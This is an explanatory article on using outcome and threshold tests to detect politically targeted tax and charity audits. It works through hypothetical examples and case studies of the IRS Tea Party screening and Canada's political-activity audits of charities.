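# Outcome tests and threshold tests for politically targeted audits

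## What a low hit rate among audited critics is meant to show

A politically targeted audit is an audit, inspection or investigation that a public authority opens on a person or organisation because they oppose those in power. Tax offices are the usual example, but a financial regulator, a labour inspectorate or a prosecutor can do the same. Targeting is hard to prove in a single case because authorities keep their selection rules confidential, and a critic who receives an audit notice may have given good cause for it. Researchers therefore look for signs of targeting across many cases, using methods from the study of discrimination, where economists and statisticians have long examined whether lenders, police officers and judges hold different groups to different standards.

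Here, a "critic" is a person or organisation publicly opposed to those in power, and a "non-critic" is anyone else. If an authority audits critics on weaker suspicion than it requires for non-critics, its audits of critics should find violations less often. The outcome test compares how often audits find violations in each group. The threshold test, a more elaborate statistical model, tries to estimate the level of suspicion that triggers an audit in each group. Both tests rest on the same assumptions about how an authority chooses its cases.

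### How suspicion becomes an audit

No tax authority can audit everyone, so each has to choose whom to audit. The IRS, the federal tax agency of the United States, processed 271.4 million returns and other forms in fiscal year 2025 and closed 497,621 audits. Its examination and collection staff fell from 27,217 in fiscal 2024 to 17,517 by January 2026, according to an inspector general's figures reported by CFO Brew, a news site for finance executives. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) describe the agency's choice as partly a prediction about who has underreported tax that an audit would uncover, and partly a policy decision about which kinds of underreporting to pursue.

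In the standard model, the authority has some information about each candidate, such as the tax return, reports from banks and employers, past audits and perhaps a tip. Risk is the probability of a violation given that information. The authority audits the candidates whose risk reaches a certain level, the suspicion threshold, and no others. The threshold doesn't have to be written down. If an office ranks all its candidates by risk and works down the list until its staff run out of time, its threshold is the risk of the last case it reached. With a single list, everyone faces the same threshold. The office applies a double standard if it works further down a separate list of critics than its list of everyone else, or if it moves critics up a common list.

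An outsider with access to the records can compute two numbers for each group. The audit rate is the share of the group's audit pool, meaning everyone the authority could have audited, that the authority did audit. The hit rate is the share of those audits that found a violation. Writing R for risk and t for the threshold that a group faces:

audit rate = Pr(R ≥ t)

hit rate = average of R among members with R ≥ t

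*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) sets out this model for police searches of cars. On a curve showing the distribution of risk R in a group, the audit rate is the area to the right of the threshold t, and the expected hit rate is the average risk of the people in that area. An outsider never sees R or t and has to infer the thresholds from the two rates.

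Gaebler and Goel (2025), in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, define risk as the true probability given everything the decision maker knows, including group membership. An authority's own estimate of a critic's risk can differ from this true probability.

### Why audit rates do not settle the matter

A benchmark test compares the audit rates of critics and non-critics, but a gap between these rates can arise even when the authority applies the same risk threshold to both groups. Suppose an authority audits 150 of 1,000 critics and 50 of 1,000 non-critics. If it audits everyone with a risk above 40%, it would produce this threefold gap whenever 150 of the critics and only 50 of the non-critics exceed that threshold.

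Critics may well differ from other taxpayers in their actual risk of noncompliance. Cullen, Turner and Washington (2021), in *Political Alignment, Attitudes toward Government, and Tax Evasion*, followed strongly partisan US counties through elections in which the presidency changed party. When a county's voters became aligned with the new president's party, taxpayers there reported more of the kinds of income that are easy to hide and made fewer suspect claims for the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for low earners. Audits fell, and so did audits that found additional tax owed. The evidence covers whole counties, not publicly active opponents, who may behave quite differently (some will be extra careful because they expect scrutiny). Still, noncompliance can evidently rise with political opposition.

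Ordinary audit policy can also create a gap in audit rates. According to the IRS's *Compliance presence* page, the agency examined 6.6% of individual taxpayers with incomes of $10 million or more for tax year 2021, compared with 0.9% of those with incomes between $1 million and $5 million. If a government's best-known critics include a number of very rich donors, the critics as a group will face more audits even under a nonpolitical policy.

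Elzayn and colleagues estimate that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, though it neither collects nor observes race. Among EITC claimants, the gap persisted when they compared people with similar amounts of underreported tax, so higher underreporting by Black claimants does not explain it. Much of it came from a policy decision to pursue overclaimed credits ahead of other kinds of underreporting. That may be a bad policy, and the disparity is a serious finding in its own right. But the study is also the clearest warning from tax data that a gap in audit rates alone does not show whether the cause is hostility, real differences in compliance or a choice of priorities.

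An analyst can try to repair the benchmark test by comparing critics with non-critics who resemble them in income, industry, past record and so on. This works if the analyst has all the relevant information the authority had. Gaebler and Goel point out that benchmark studies generally rely on this assumption, which is usually unstated. An analyst who has never seen the informants' letters or the bank reports cannot adjust for them.

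Researchers must also decide which population to use as a baseline, which the literature calls the denominator problem. Studies of traffic policing have compared the drivers whom police stop with local residents, licensed drivers, arrestees and, in one study that Simoiu and colleagues cite, the drivers not at fault in two-car collisions. These populations can differ in racial make-up, so the measured disparity depends on which one the researcher picks. Similarly, a researcher could compare the audit risk of a newspaper owner who is critical of the government with that of all taxpayers, all company owners, or owners of media firms of similar size, and each comparison could give a different answer.

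### Becker's argument and its reversal

In his 1957 book on the economics of discrimination, Gary Becker, an economist at the University of Chicago, treated prejudice as something with a price. *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making* (Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy, 2022) cites his idea that prejudiced people behave as though they would accept a cost to indulge their prejudice. Researchers can therefore look for bias in what the decisions yield.

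Becker (1993), in *Nobel Lecture*, applied this to mortgages. Studies at the time compared the chances of getting a loan for minority and white applicants with similar incomes and credit histories. Becker thought this was the wrong procedure and proposed looking at the profits on the loans that banks had made. A bank that discriminates against minority applicants will accept a barely profitable white applicant but reject an equally profitable minority applicant. The minority applicants it accepts are therefore better risks on the whole, so the bank should earn more on their loans. Researchers don't have to reconstruct the credit file to use this test, because the loan officer has already weighed its contents and the repayments give some indication of the officer's threshold for approving a loan.

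Bias against a group makes its loans perform better, because lenders hold its applicants to a higher standard. The effect is reversed for searches and audits, which people do not want. Officials audit members of a disfavoured group on weaker grounds, so those audits succeed less often. Ayres (2002), in *Outcome Tests of Racial Disparities in Police Practices*, describes the general procedure as checking whether the outcomes that the decision maker cares about differ systematically between groups. What the decision maker cares about matters because a success rate reveals little about the standards of an official who was never trying to find violations.

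Knowles, Persico and Todd (1999), in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, ran the reversed test on 1,582 vehicle searches in Maryland. Black motorists made up 63% of the people searched, which would look like strong evidence of prejudice on a benchmark test. Police found drugs in 34% of their searches of Black drivers and 32% of their searches of white drivers, a difference that chance could easily explain. Knowles and colleagues concluded that the gap in search rates between Black and white motorists was consistent with police who only wanted to find drugs. The hit rate for Hispanic drivers was 11%, which by the same reasoning suggests that police searched them on less suspicion, though only 97 of the searches involved Hispanic drivers. The political scientist Sanford Gordon later applied this style of reasoning to federal corruption prosecutions of Democrats and Republicans.

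### A worked example

Suppose there are 1,000 critics and 1,000 non-critics with the same distribution of risk. In each group, 50 people have a 60% risk, 100 have a 20% risk and 850 have a 2% risk. The authority sets an audit threshold of 40% risk for non-critics and 10% for critics.

| Risk | Members of each group | Expected violations | Audits of non-critics | Audits of critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
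| 60% | 50 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| 20% | 100 | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| 2% | 850 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 67 | 50 | 150 |

The authority audits 50 non-critics and can expect 30 hits, a hit rate of 60%. It audits 150 critics and can expect 50 hits, a hit rate of 33%. The audit rates, 15% for critics and 5% for non-critics, are the same as in the earlier case, where critics really did have more high-risk members and everyone faced a 40% threshold, but the hit rate among critics distinguishes the two cases. If each of the 150 high-risk critics in the earlier case had a 60% chance of a violation, the authority could expect 90 hits from its 150 audits of critics, and both groups would have a hit rate of 60%.

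The critics' 33% hit rate is an average over two very different sets of audits. Fifty of the audits would also have taken place under the non-critics' threshold, and 60% of those succeed. The other 100 take place only because the critics' threshold is lower, and 20% of those succeed. Becker's argument is about cases right at the threshold, which economists call marginal, and the 100 extra audits are the closest this example has to them. The average combines these with cases that any authority would have audited, which is why the hit rate is so far above the 10% threshold. If the model holds, a group's expected hit rate can't be lower than its threshold, since every audited case has a risk at or above the threshold. But the hit rate doesn't determine the exact threshold, because any threshold above 2% and up to 20% would have led to the same 150 audits of critics.

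Geoffrey Tootell, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston and a co-author of the mortgage study Becker had criticised, pressed this point in a 1993 reply. He argued that detecting discrimination from defaults requires comparing the marginal minority loan with the marginal white loan, and that average default rates reveal neither. He added that default records omit rejected applicants, the people a discriminating bank has wronged. Audit records have a similar gap. The natural comparison for the 100 extra critics is the 100 non-critics with a 20% risk, but the authority did not audit them, so nobody learns how many had broken the rules.

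Comparing average hit rates gives the right answer in the example because the example assigns the two groups identical risks. Real groups rarely have identical risks, so their average hit rates can differ even when both face the same audit threshold. This is the problem of infra-marginality.

The example also shows who is harmed by a double standard. Becker's biased lender gives up profit. An authority that audits a critic with an 11% risk while passing over a non-critic with a 39% risk also gives up hits. But in this example nobody's risk lies between 20% and 60%, so moving the 100 extra audits to the non-critics at 20% would yield the same 20 expected hits. The authority loses nothing by its bias, while 100 critics go through an audit that non-critics with the same risk escape.

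### A double standard without a known motive

Economists distinguish two reasons why a decision maker might treat groups differently. In taste-based discrimination, which Becker studied, the decision maker dislikes a group and accepts worse results to act on that dislike. In statistical discrimination, which Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow analysed in the early 1970s, the decision maker has no such dislike but uses group membership to predict outcomes. Suppose that, among firms with a given kind of tax return, critics have a 45% chance of a violation and non-critics 35%. An authority that audits any firm with at least a 40% chance would audit the critics but not the non-critics. Their criticism counted towards the decision to audit them, but the authority applied the same threshold to every firm, and the outcome test is not designed to detect statistical discrimination of this kind.

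US police may not generally use race to decide whom to search, even where it would make searches more efficient, as Simoiu and colleagues note. Many people would say that a tax authority likewise should not treat criticism of the government as a sign of fraud. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) found both racial bias and statistical discrimination in New York City bail decisions. They concluded that outcome tests miss an important source of discrimination and cannot rule out every violation of US anti-discrimination law. Equal hit rates would therefore not clear an authority of using political opposition as evidence of fraud.

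A difference in thresholds does not establish dislike. Hull (2021), in *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, adds biased beliefs to the possible causes. If the authority in the table applied a 40% threshold to everyone in good faith, but wrongly believed that the 100 critics with a 20% risk had a 45% risk, it would audit them. The records would show 150 audits and about 50 hits, just as if it had deliberately lowered the threshold to 10%. Hull shows that a gap between marginal cases can rule out accurate, even-handed prediction, but does not in general reveal whether animus or error produced the gap. Gaebler and Goel measure thresholds against true risk, so they count the mistaken authority as applying an unintended double standard.

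In Canay and colleagues' model, the threshold combines the decision maker's tastes, the costs of the decision and errors of prediction or measurement, and any of these can differ between groups. Critics might be cheaper to audit, for example because newspapers have already published the relevant documents, and a cheaper audit is worth opening at a lower risk of a violation. Canay and colleagues also show that comparing marginal cases can mislead if the threshold varies within a group for reasons the analyst cannot observe, even if those reasons are unrelated to group membership. Hull is more optimistic, largely because he defines bias as a departure from accurate prediction and does not tie it to a particular model of the decision maker's information. His definition seems more practical for political audits, because outsiders have little hope of learning what an audit office was thinking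 but a better chance of learning whether its choices fit any accurate and even-handed prediction of violations.

The outcome test also only compares the two thresholds, so it can't show whether either is right. The authority in the example could be harassing critics by auditing them at a 10% threshold, or it could be neglecting its duty by auditing everyone else only at 40%, perhaps because the non-critics include friends of the government it prefers not to disturb. It could end the double standard by raising the critics' threshold to 40%, for a total of 100 audits and 60 expected hits, or by lowering the other threshold to 10%, for a total of 300 audits and 100 expected hits. Hit rates don't show which remedy is better. An authority that used a 3% threshold for both groups would pass the test, however intrusive its audits were.

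## Deciding who counts as a critic, who could have been audited and what counts as a violation

The worked example took the groups, the audit pool and the violations as given. A researcher with real records has to define all three before computing any rate, and changing a definition can shift the rates as much as a double standard would. Ideally the researcher writes the definitions down before looking at any audit results, because someone who has seen the results can often find a definition that gives the answer they hoped for.

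### Coding critics

Party registration is the easiest record to use where it exists. Many US states list voters by party, so a researcher can establish people's affiliation well before an audit without having to judge their views. But registering with the opposition party doesn't mean someone publicly opposes the government, and companies and charities don't register at all. Donations to opposition candidates show more commitment and are usually dated. However, donors are disproportionately rich, and the IRS audits rich people more often for non-political reasons. Some business donors also give to both sides.

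Public statements come closest to the definition of a critic used here, but someone has to read the speeches and articles and decide what counts as opposition. Two people should do this separately, so that their rate of disagreement gives some idea of the error. Searching organisations' names for keywords takes much less work, and anyone can repeat it. But it finds only organisations whose names signal their politics, and it will occasionally include a non-political group, such as a veterans' club with "Patriots" in its name.

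Whichever record the researcher uses must predate the audit, because an audit can turn a quiet business owner into a public critic, particularly if it finds nothing. In the earlier case where everyone faced a 40% threshold, both hit rates were 60%. Suppose ten non-critics whose audits found nothing then complain to the newspapers, and the researcher codes them as critics. The critics' hit rate falls to 56% (90 hits in 160 audits instead of 150) and the non-critics' rises to 75% (30 hits in 40 audits instead of 50), although the authority treated everyone alike. Coders also shouldn't see the audit results, because knowing them can affect how they classify borderline cases and create the same false gap.

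Random coding errors tend to hide a double standard. If the coders in the worked example put a random fifth of each group into the other one, the expected hit rates move from 33% and 60% to 35% and 49%, which cuts the gap by about half.

### A keyword list at the US tax agency

The IRS itself used keywords to pick out political groups, in a screening programme that became a national scandal in 2013. American charities and "social welfare" organisations can apply to the agency for recognition as tax-exempt. Charities may not intervene in election campaigns, and social welfare organisations may do so only if it is not their primary activity. In 2010, IRS staff in Cincinnati began sending applications from groups with "Tea Party" (a conservative protest movement of the Obama years) in their names to a specialist team for closer review. According to the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's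 *TIGTA Releases Report on IRS Mishandling of EO Applications of Conservative Groups* (2013), by June 2011 the criteria also covered "Patriots", "9/12 Project" (another conservative movement), an interest in government spending, debt or taxes, and statements criticising how the country was being run, which is close to a definition of a critic.

These were reviews of applications, not audits, but they raise the same questions about who was selected for closer review and on what evidence. By the end of May 2012 the specialist team had 298 applications. A chart reproduced in the Don't Mess With Taxes blog post *Tax inspector office agrees with IRS* puts the share from groups with one of the three listed names at 32.2%, or about 96. In an internal assessment from July 2012, the IRS judged political leaning "based solely on the name" and classed about three quarters of 199 social welfare applicants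 and slightly over half of 84 charities as conservative. The assessment appears in the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *Review of Selected Criteria Used to Identify Tax-Exempt Applications for Review* (2017). Its figures imply roughly 190 conservative groups, about twice the number with one of the three listed names.

The inspector general's staff read the 296 files with complete documentation and found no indication of significant campaign intervention in 91 of them. Only 17 of the 91 came from groups with the listed names. If a hit is an application with such indications, the hit rate was about 82% for groups with the listed names and 63% for the others. On its face, this is the opposite of what we would expect if the IRS had reviewed Tea Party groups on weaker grounds than the others.

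The inspector general's staff also sampled social welfare applications that the IRS had not sent to the specialists. They found 16 with indications of significant campaign intervention, none from a group with a listed name. From the samples they estimated that the IRS had missed about 185 such applications. They also concluded that every application with a listed name had gone to the specialists. A listed name was therefore enough to trigger a review whatever the file contained, while other groups could escape review despite signs of significant campaigning. The hit rate for the listed names was high because many of those applications contained such signs, even though the IRS had selected them by name. IRS officials disputed the finding on the 91 files, arguing that applicants often describe their plans vaguely and that experienced staff can recognise likely campaigning even when the application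 doesn't mention it.

If the inspector general had defined a hit as a refusal, the hit rate would have been zero for everyone. By December 2012 the IRS had approved 108 of the 296 applications and refused none. Another 28 applicants had withdrawn, and 160 were still waiting, some for more than three years.

The IRS also used keywords associated with the left. The 2017 review examined 17 further criteria, including "Progressive", "Occupy" and successors to ACORN, a left-leaning network of community organisers, as well as some that sounded more conservative, such as "We the People". For 16 of the 17, the IRS had no list of the cases it had selected. The inspector general's staff used other records to identify 146 cases with signs of political activity that the IRS had processed while the criteria were in use, and they could confirm that the criteria had led to the review of 83. The Treasury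 Inspector General for Tax Administration's *Agency Statement On Audit Report* (2017) said that these criteria affected far fewer organisations than those in the 2013 report, but that the two sets were difficult to compare in aggregate.

If a researcher counts only conservative groups as critics, the comparison group will include progressive groups that the IRS also picked by name. If the IRS reviewed both on weak evidence, both hit rates will be low, and the outcome test may find no difference. Counting conservative, progressive and other applicants separately could help distinguish hostility to the government's opponents from suspicion of political groups in general. Who counts as a critic also depends on the date. The 2017 review goes back to 2004, when a Republican was president and a progressive group was more likely to be the critic.

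### The audit pool at each stage

An authority makes several decisions about a case and could apply a double standard in any of them. When it decides whether to open an audit, the audit pool is everyone it has the power to audit. When officials decide whether to widen an audit to more years or issues, the pool is the set of open audits, and a hit is a widened audit that finds something the narrower one would have missed. When they decide whether to impose a penalty, the pool is the set of audits that found a violation. Everyone in that pool has already broken a rule, so a hit must be defined differently, such as a penalty that survives an appeal.

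A double standard at one stage also changes which cases reach the next. If an office opens audits of critics on weaker suspicion than it requires for others, more of the critics' audits will be weak cases. If officials then apply the same standard to everyone when deciding which audits to widen, they will widen a smaller share of the critics' audits than of other people's. A researcher who looked only at this stage could conclude that the office favours critics.

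In the American case, the specialist team wrote to 170 applicants for more information. It asked 27 of them about their donors, which the IRS later classed as unnecessary. Thirteen of the 27, nearly half, had one of the listed names, compared with a third of all the team's cases. With numbers this small the difference could be chance, but a researcher who looked only at which applications went to the team would miss any such difference.

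To define a pool, the researcher also needs records of the cases that officials considered but did not audit, and authorities often keep these badly. The Canada Revenue Agency's *Internal Audit* (2025) traced how the agency's charities directorate moved from a lead, through a risk assessment, to an audit between 2020 and 2023. It found that some files lacked documentation of supervisors' approval, and that staff in the division that looks for terrorist financing did not consistently record why they had decided against an audit. It also found the directorate's data too limited and scattered to help much in checking the directorate's impartiality.

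### Canada's political-activity audits

The same directorate had been at the centre of a dispute a decade earlier. Under the agency's policy at the time, a Canadian charity could spend up to 10% of its resources on non-partisan political activity, such as urging the public to press for a change in the law, but could not support or oppose a party or candidate. In 2012 the Conservative government of Stephen Harper gave the agency extra money to enforce these rules, in a programme that CTV News later reported cost $13.4 million. *Stephen Harper's CRA* (2014), published by the Broadbent Institute, a left-leaning think tank, noted that the natural resources minister had blamed "environmental and other radical groups" for blocking development projects, and that the environment minister had accused environmental groups of money laundering. It argued that the agency's scrutiny was biased against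 the government's critics and called for an independent inquiry.

The Canada Revenue Agency's *Charities Program Update* (2014) gives the agency's own account of how it selected charities for audit. A dedicated team looked for candidates in annual returns, public complaints, media reports and referrals from colleagues, and had screened 403 files by January 2014. If the only apparent problem lay outside a charity's political activities, the team was to pass the file to the regular audit programme. It was to monitor charities with minor political issues or send them a reminder letter, and to audit those that appeared to have breached the political rules. The team also considered the severity of the suspected breach, the charity's record and the money involved, and tried to include all regions and all four legal categories of charity. That last aim complicates any test, because if the team took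 weaker cases to fill a category, it was using different suspicion thresholds for reasons unrelated to criticism of the government.

By March 2015 the team had chosen all 60 charities it planned to audit. The Canada Revenue Agency's *Charities Program Update* (2015) lists 2 charities for the relief of poverty, 14 for education, 7 for religion and 37 (62%) for "other purposes", a category that includes environmental, human rights and animal welfare groups. The selection looks badly skewed compared with all Canadian charities, 23% of which are in that category, but only moderately skewed compared with the charities that reported political activity, almost half of which are.

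The size of the audit pool is just as uncertain. Sixty charities are 0.07% of the roughly 86,000 on the register and 12% of the 485 that declared political activity in their returns. The second pool seems more natural for this programme, but it depends on what charities chose to declare. The Broadbent Institute compared five audited charities that had criticised the government with four right-leaning think tanks. Each of the five declared between 1% and 8% political activity a year, while the think tanks declared none. The institute quoted publications from right-leaning charities that seemed to meet the agency's definition of political activity. If it was right, the second pool leaves out the charities that critics of the programme thought the agency was sparing.

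The institute knew only of audits that charities had disclosed themselves, because Canadian law forbids the agency to name the charities it is auditing. Of the four think tanks in its comparison, the institute listed two as not audited, and the other two had declined to comment. A charity that thinks the government is persecuting it has much more reason to disclose an audit than one on good terms with the government. The agency does name charities when it revokes or annuls their registration or sanctions them, but those are all hits. It isn't known how many of the 60 charities were critics, and nobody can compute the critics' hit rate without access to the confidential files. The published totals only allow a comparison of political-activity audits with ordinary charity audits.

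### What counts as a hit

A Liberal government took office in late 2015 and soon began winding the programme down. The following January, the Canada Revenue Agency (2016) reported that it had finished 30 audits, had 24 under way and would not start the remaining six. Only five of the 30 had led to a decision to revoke a charity's registration, all primarily for reasons other than political activity. The revenue minister, Diane Lebouthillier, said the results showed "substantial compliance" with the rules on political activity.

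Vivian Krause, a Canadian writer who had campaigned against foreign funding of charities' political work, later gave a parliamentary committee a very different summary. She said that the agency audited 42 charities for their political activity and that 41 were "not fully compliant", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

Both statements fit the agency's records. The Canada Revenue Agency's *Report on the Charities Program 2015-2016* lists the outcomes of the 42 audits it had concluded by 30 September 2016. One found no problem. Nine ended in education letters, which point out minor concerns, and 24 in compliance agreements, which address moderate ones. The other eight ended in five notices of intention to revoke, one revocation, one voluntary revocation and one annulment. Krause's figure of 41 includes every audit except the one that found no problem. But the audits also covered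 finances, control over resources and gifts to other organisations, so 41 is not the number of charities that broke the political rules. The minister was referring only to those rules, and to the 30 audits finished by the time of the statement.

In its 2015 update, the agency also reported that of the 845 ordinary audits it completed in the 2013–14 fiscal year, 112 required no action, 514 led to education letters, 139 to compliance agreements and 36 to notices of intention to revoke. The comparison depends heavily on which of these outcomes count as hits.

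| Definition of a hit | Political-activity audits (42) | Ordinary audits, 2013–14 (845) |
|---|---|---|
| Any outcome except "no problem" or "no action" | 41 (98%) | 733 (87%) |
| Compliance agreement or a more serious outcome | 32 (76%) | 206 (24%) |
| Notice of intention to revoke, or revocation | 6 (14%) | 36 (4%) |
| Decision to revoke mainly for political activity | 0 of the first 30 | no equivalent |

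Under the first three definitions, the political-activity audits succeeded more often than the ordinary ones, whereas a lower suspicion threshold should make them succeed less often. Under the fourth, none had succeeded by January 2016. A defender and an opponent of the programme could therefore each accurately quote a row that supports their view.

The first definition is the least informative because it counts a clerical slip the same as a revocation. Mondaq's *CRA publishes first ever report on the charities program*, a commentary by lawyers, notes that the agency has sent education letters over technical errors in annual returns and minor mistakes on donation receipts. An auditor who looks hard enough will find some of these at almost any organisation. The ordinary rate under this definition also varies by year. It was 92% in 2012–13 and 94% in 2015–16, and the Canada Revenue Agency's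 *Report on the Charities Program 2016 to 2018* implies 94% and 91% for the next two years. Under the second definition, the ordinary rate stayed between 24% and 32% in all five years, far below 76%.

The best definition of a violation for testing how the agency opened these audits would be a breach of the rules on political activity. The team's procedure was to send files with only non-political problems elsewhere, so a suspected political breach should have been the reason for an audit. The agency reported finding some breaches, including partisan activity and poor tracking of political spending, but did not publish in how many audits it found one. The fourth row of the table is a poor substitute, since a charity can break the political rules without losing its registration.

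The large gap in the second row also calls for some caution. The agency chose some of its ordinary audits at random, which probably lowered their hit rate. It also decided what counted as a breach, under rules that left it a lot of discretion. The Consultation Panel on the Political Activities of Charities (2017), five experts appointed by the minister, pointed out that the law did not clearly define "political activities" and that the 10% limit was the agency's own interpretation. According to CTV News, the agency told the charity Citizens for Public Justice that publishing how each member of parliament had voted on an anti-poverty motion was political activity.

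Researchers also have to decide when a finding becomes final. The Canada Revenue Agency said in later figures for a Senate committee that its "revocations" include proposals still under objection or appeal, and that it records only one outcome for each audit even if there were several. Between June 2005 and March 2016, its appeals branch upheld 100 notices of intention to revoke for cause and overturned 10, and 25 were still under review. Counting only final decisions would remove some hits, and researchers might have to wait years for the pending cases to be decided.

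The rules may also change. The Government of Canada's *Government Response to the Report of the Consultation Panel* describes later legislation that kept the ban on partisan activity but relaxed the restrictions on other political activity, retroactively for charities registered as of 14 September 2018. A test of the earlier audits should still use the rules in force when the agency opened those audits, because those were the rules it suspected charities of breaking.

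### Audits that never reached a result

When the agency published the 42 outcomes, it had finished the work on another 12 audits and was waiting for the charities to respond. In May 2017, the minister asked the agency to suspend all action on the remaining audits and objections, according to the Canada Revenue Agency's *Minister Lebouthillier welcomes the Panel Report on the public consultations on charities* (2017). Up to 12 of the 54 audits may therefore never have had a final result. The six charities that the agency selected but never began to audit belong in a study of selection, but they can't count towards a hit rate.

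The simplest approach is to leave out unfinished audits. This works if they resemble the finished ones, but the order in which audits finish is often related to their results. By March 2015 the agency had completed 21 political-activity audits, and five (24%) had led to a notice of intention to revoke. Eighteen months later, notices and revocations together came to 6 of 42 (14%). Another approach is to count only hits within a fixed period, such as three years from the opening of each audit, and to use the same period for critics and non-critics. An office that drags out its audits of critics will then show fewer hits among them, so the researcher should also report how long the audits took.

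Computing the hit rate twice, counting every unfinished audit first as a miss and then as a hit, gives the range in which the final rate must fall. For the 54 Canadian audits, the share ending in a compliance agreement or something more serious must lie between 59% (32 of 54) and 81% (44 of 54). Both are far above the 24% for ordinary audits, so the missing results can't reverse that comparison. For any outcome other than "no problem", the range is 76% to 98%, which includes the ordinary rate of 87%. The low end is unlikely because all 12 unfinished audits would have to find no problem, when only one of the first 42 did.

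An unfinished audit can still be a heavy burden. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives (CCPA), a left-leaning think tank, had been under audit since 2013 and was still waiting in May 2017 for confirmation that its audit was among those suspended. In CCPA's *Ending controversial political audits, panel recommendations to free up charities good news*, its director said the think tank had spent resources defending itself for four years. If researchers leave such cases out of the hit rate, they should still report how many there were in each group and how long they stayed open.

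## Comparing the hit rates

Consider an invented tax authority with 10,000 non-critics and 1,000 critics in its audit pool. Its records for one year look like this:

| Group | Audit pool | Audits | Audit rate | Hits | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-critics | 10,000 | 400 | 4% | 200 | 50% |
| Critics | 1,000 | 120 | 12% | 36 | 30% |

The authority audited critics at three times the rate it audited non-critics, and its success rate was 20 percentage points lower for critics. By Becker's reasoning, we would expect this if the authority required less suspicion to audit a critic. The same table could also arise under a single threshold if risk were distributed differently in the two groups, but we should first check whether the gap could be due to chance.

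### The margin of error

Luck matters even when the records are complete. A case with a 40% risk ends as either a hit or a miss, so the same authority with the same thresholds would get slightly different hit rates each year. The standard error measures how much the gap would typically vary for this reason. If p is a group's hit rate and n is its number of audits, then

standard error of the gap = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

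The variance of the hit rate is 0.5 × 0.5 / 400 = 0.000625 for the non-critics and 0.3 × 0.7 / 120 = 0.00175 for the critics. The standard error of the gap is the square root of their sum, 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points. Two standard errors either side of the gap gives a 95% interval of about 10 to 30 points. Intervals calculated this way contain the true gap about 95% of the time, and this one excludes zero, so luck alone is a poor explanation for the gap.

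Almost three quarters of the uncertainty comes from the critics, because there are fewer audits of them, so collecting more records on non-critics would help very little. Even with 4,000 audits of non-critics instead of 400, the standard error would fall only to 4.3 points.

The formula also assumes that the audits are independent. If 40 of the 120 audits were of subsidiaries of one newspaper group, with the same accountant and disputed deduction, they would tend to succeed or fail together, and the true margin of error would be wider. Grouping the audits by owner before calculating the standard error accounts for this.

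### A dozen prominent critics

Governments that target their critics may concentrate on a few well-known people. Suppose the authority audited only 12 critics and had 4 hits. The critics' hit rate is 33%, not much higher than before, but the standard error of the gap is now 13.8 points, and the interval runs from about −11 to 44 points. The authority might be using a much lower threshold for critics, or a somewhat higher one. A newspaper could correctly report "no significant difference", but its readers might wrongly conclude that the authority had been cleared.

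The formula is also unreliable with numbers this small. A common rule of thumb is to use an exact test when either group has fewer than about five hits or five misses. If the critics' true hit rate were 50%, the same as the non-critics' rate, the binomial distribution would give a 19% chance of four or fewer hits in 12 audits. The chance would fall below 5% only for two hits or fewer. Fisher's exact test, which also allows for uncertainty in the non-critics' rate and counts gaps in either direction, gives a p-value of about 0.4 for the same result. The formula fails most clearly when none of the 12 audits is a hit, because it then gives the critics' hit rate a standard error of zero, as if the true rate were known exactly. An exact 95% interval would run from 0 to 26%.

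Pooling several years helps more than a better formula. If the authority audited 12 critics a year for five years, with 4 hits each year, and its figures for non-critics also stayed the same, the interval for the gap would narrow to between 4 and 29 points. But pooling assumes that the years are similar. If most of the audits of critics were in a year when the authority had extra staff and lowered its threshold for everyone, the pooled hit rate for critics would be low for a reason unrelated to politics. It is safer to calculate the gap within each year and then average the gaps. The researcher also has to recode who counts as a critic after any change of government.

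A pooled hit rate can hide differences between periods, as it does for the Maryland searches described earlier. Knowles and colleagues divided those searches into three periods, based on the stages of a long dispute over racial profiling. The hit rates for Black and white drivers were 34% and 28% in the first period, 38% and 29% in the second, and 31% and 36% in the third. Each of these gaps could be due to chance, but the overall rates (34% and 32%) are nearly equal partly because gaps in opposite directions cancel out.

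### Money instead of hits

Counting hits gives a $300 error the same weight as a $3 million fraud. A researcher could instead compare the average amount recovered per audit, counting misses as zero. Suppose the 200 hits among non-critics brought in $10,000 each and the 36 among critics $30,000 each. The authority then recovered $5,000 per audit of a non-critic and $9,000 per audit of a critic. It seems to apply a lower threshold to critics if the researcher compares hit rates, but a higher one if the researcher compares average recoveries.

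The two measures give different results because they suit different goals. An authority that wants to catch as many violators as possible should prefer a 50% chance of a violation to a 30% chance, but one that wants revenue should prefer a 30% chance of $30,000 to a 50% chance of $10,000. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) tested how much this choice matters, using about 72,000 random IRS audits. Selecting taxpayers by the probability that they had underreported more than $200 in tax placed a large share of the audits on people with low and middle incomes. Selecting by the expected amount instead shifted audits substantially towards people with high incomes and brought in more revenue. If a government's critics are richer than average, a revenue-seeking authority could therefore have a low hit rate among them without applying a double standard.

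Who gets audited also depends on which kind of money the IRS targets. Elzayn and colleagues simulated audits of EITC claimants and found that if the IRS targeted all underreported tax instead of overclaimed credits, it would audit Black claimants at a lower rate than others, not a higher one. Accounting for the cost of audits can change the selection again. When Black and colleagues selected audits by the return on the auditors' time, nearly all of them fell on lower-income taxpayers, whom the IRS can usually audit cheaply by post.

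The same problem affects the police data. In the published version of their paper, Knowles and colleagues note that if police cared only about large drug finds, the Maryland results would suggest bias against white drivers. They had also noticed that the Hispanic drivers caught with drugs seemed to be carrying very large amounts, though there were too few of these drivers to be sure.

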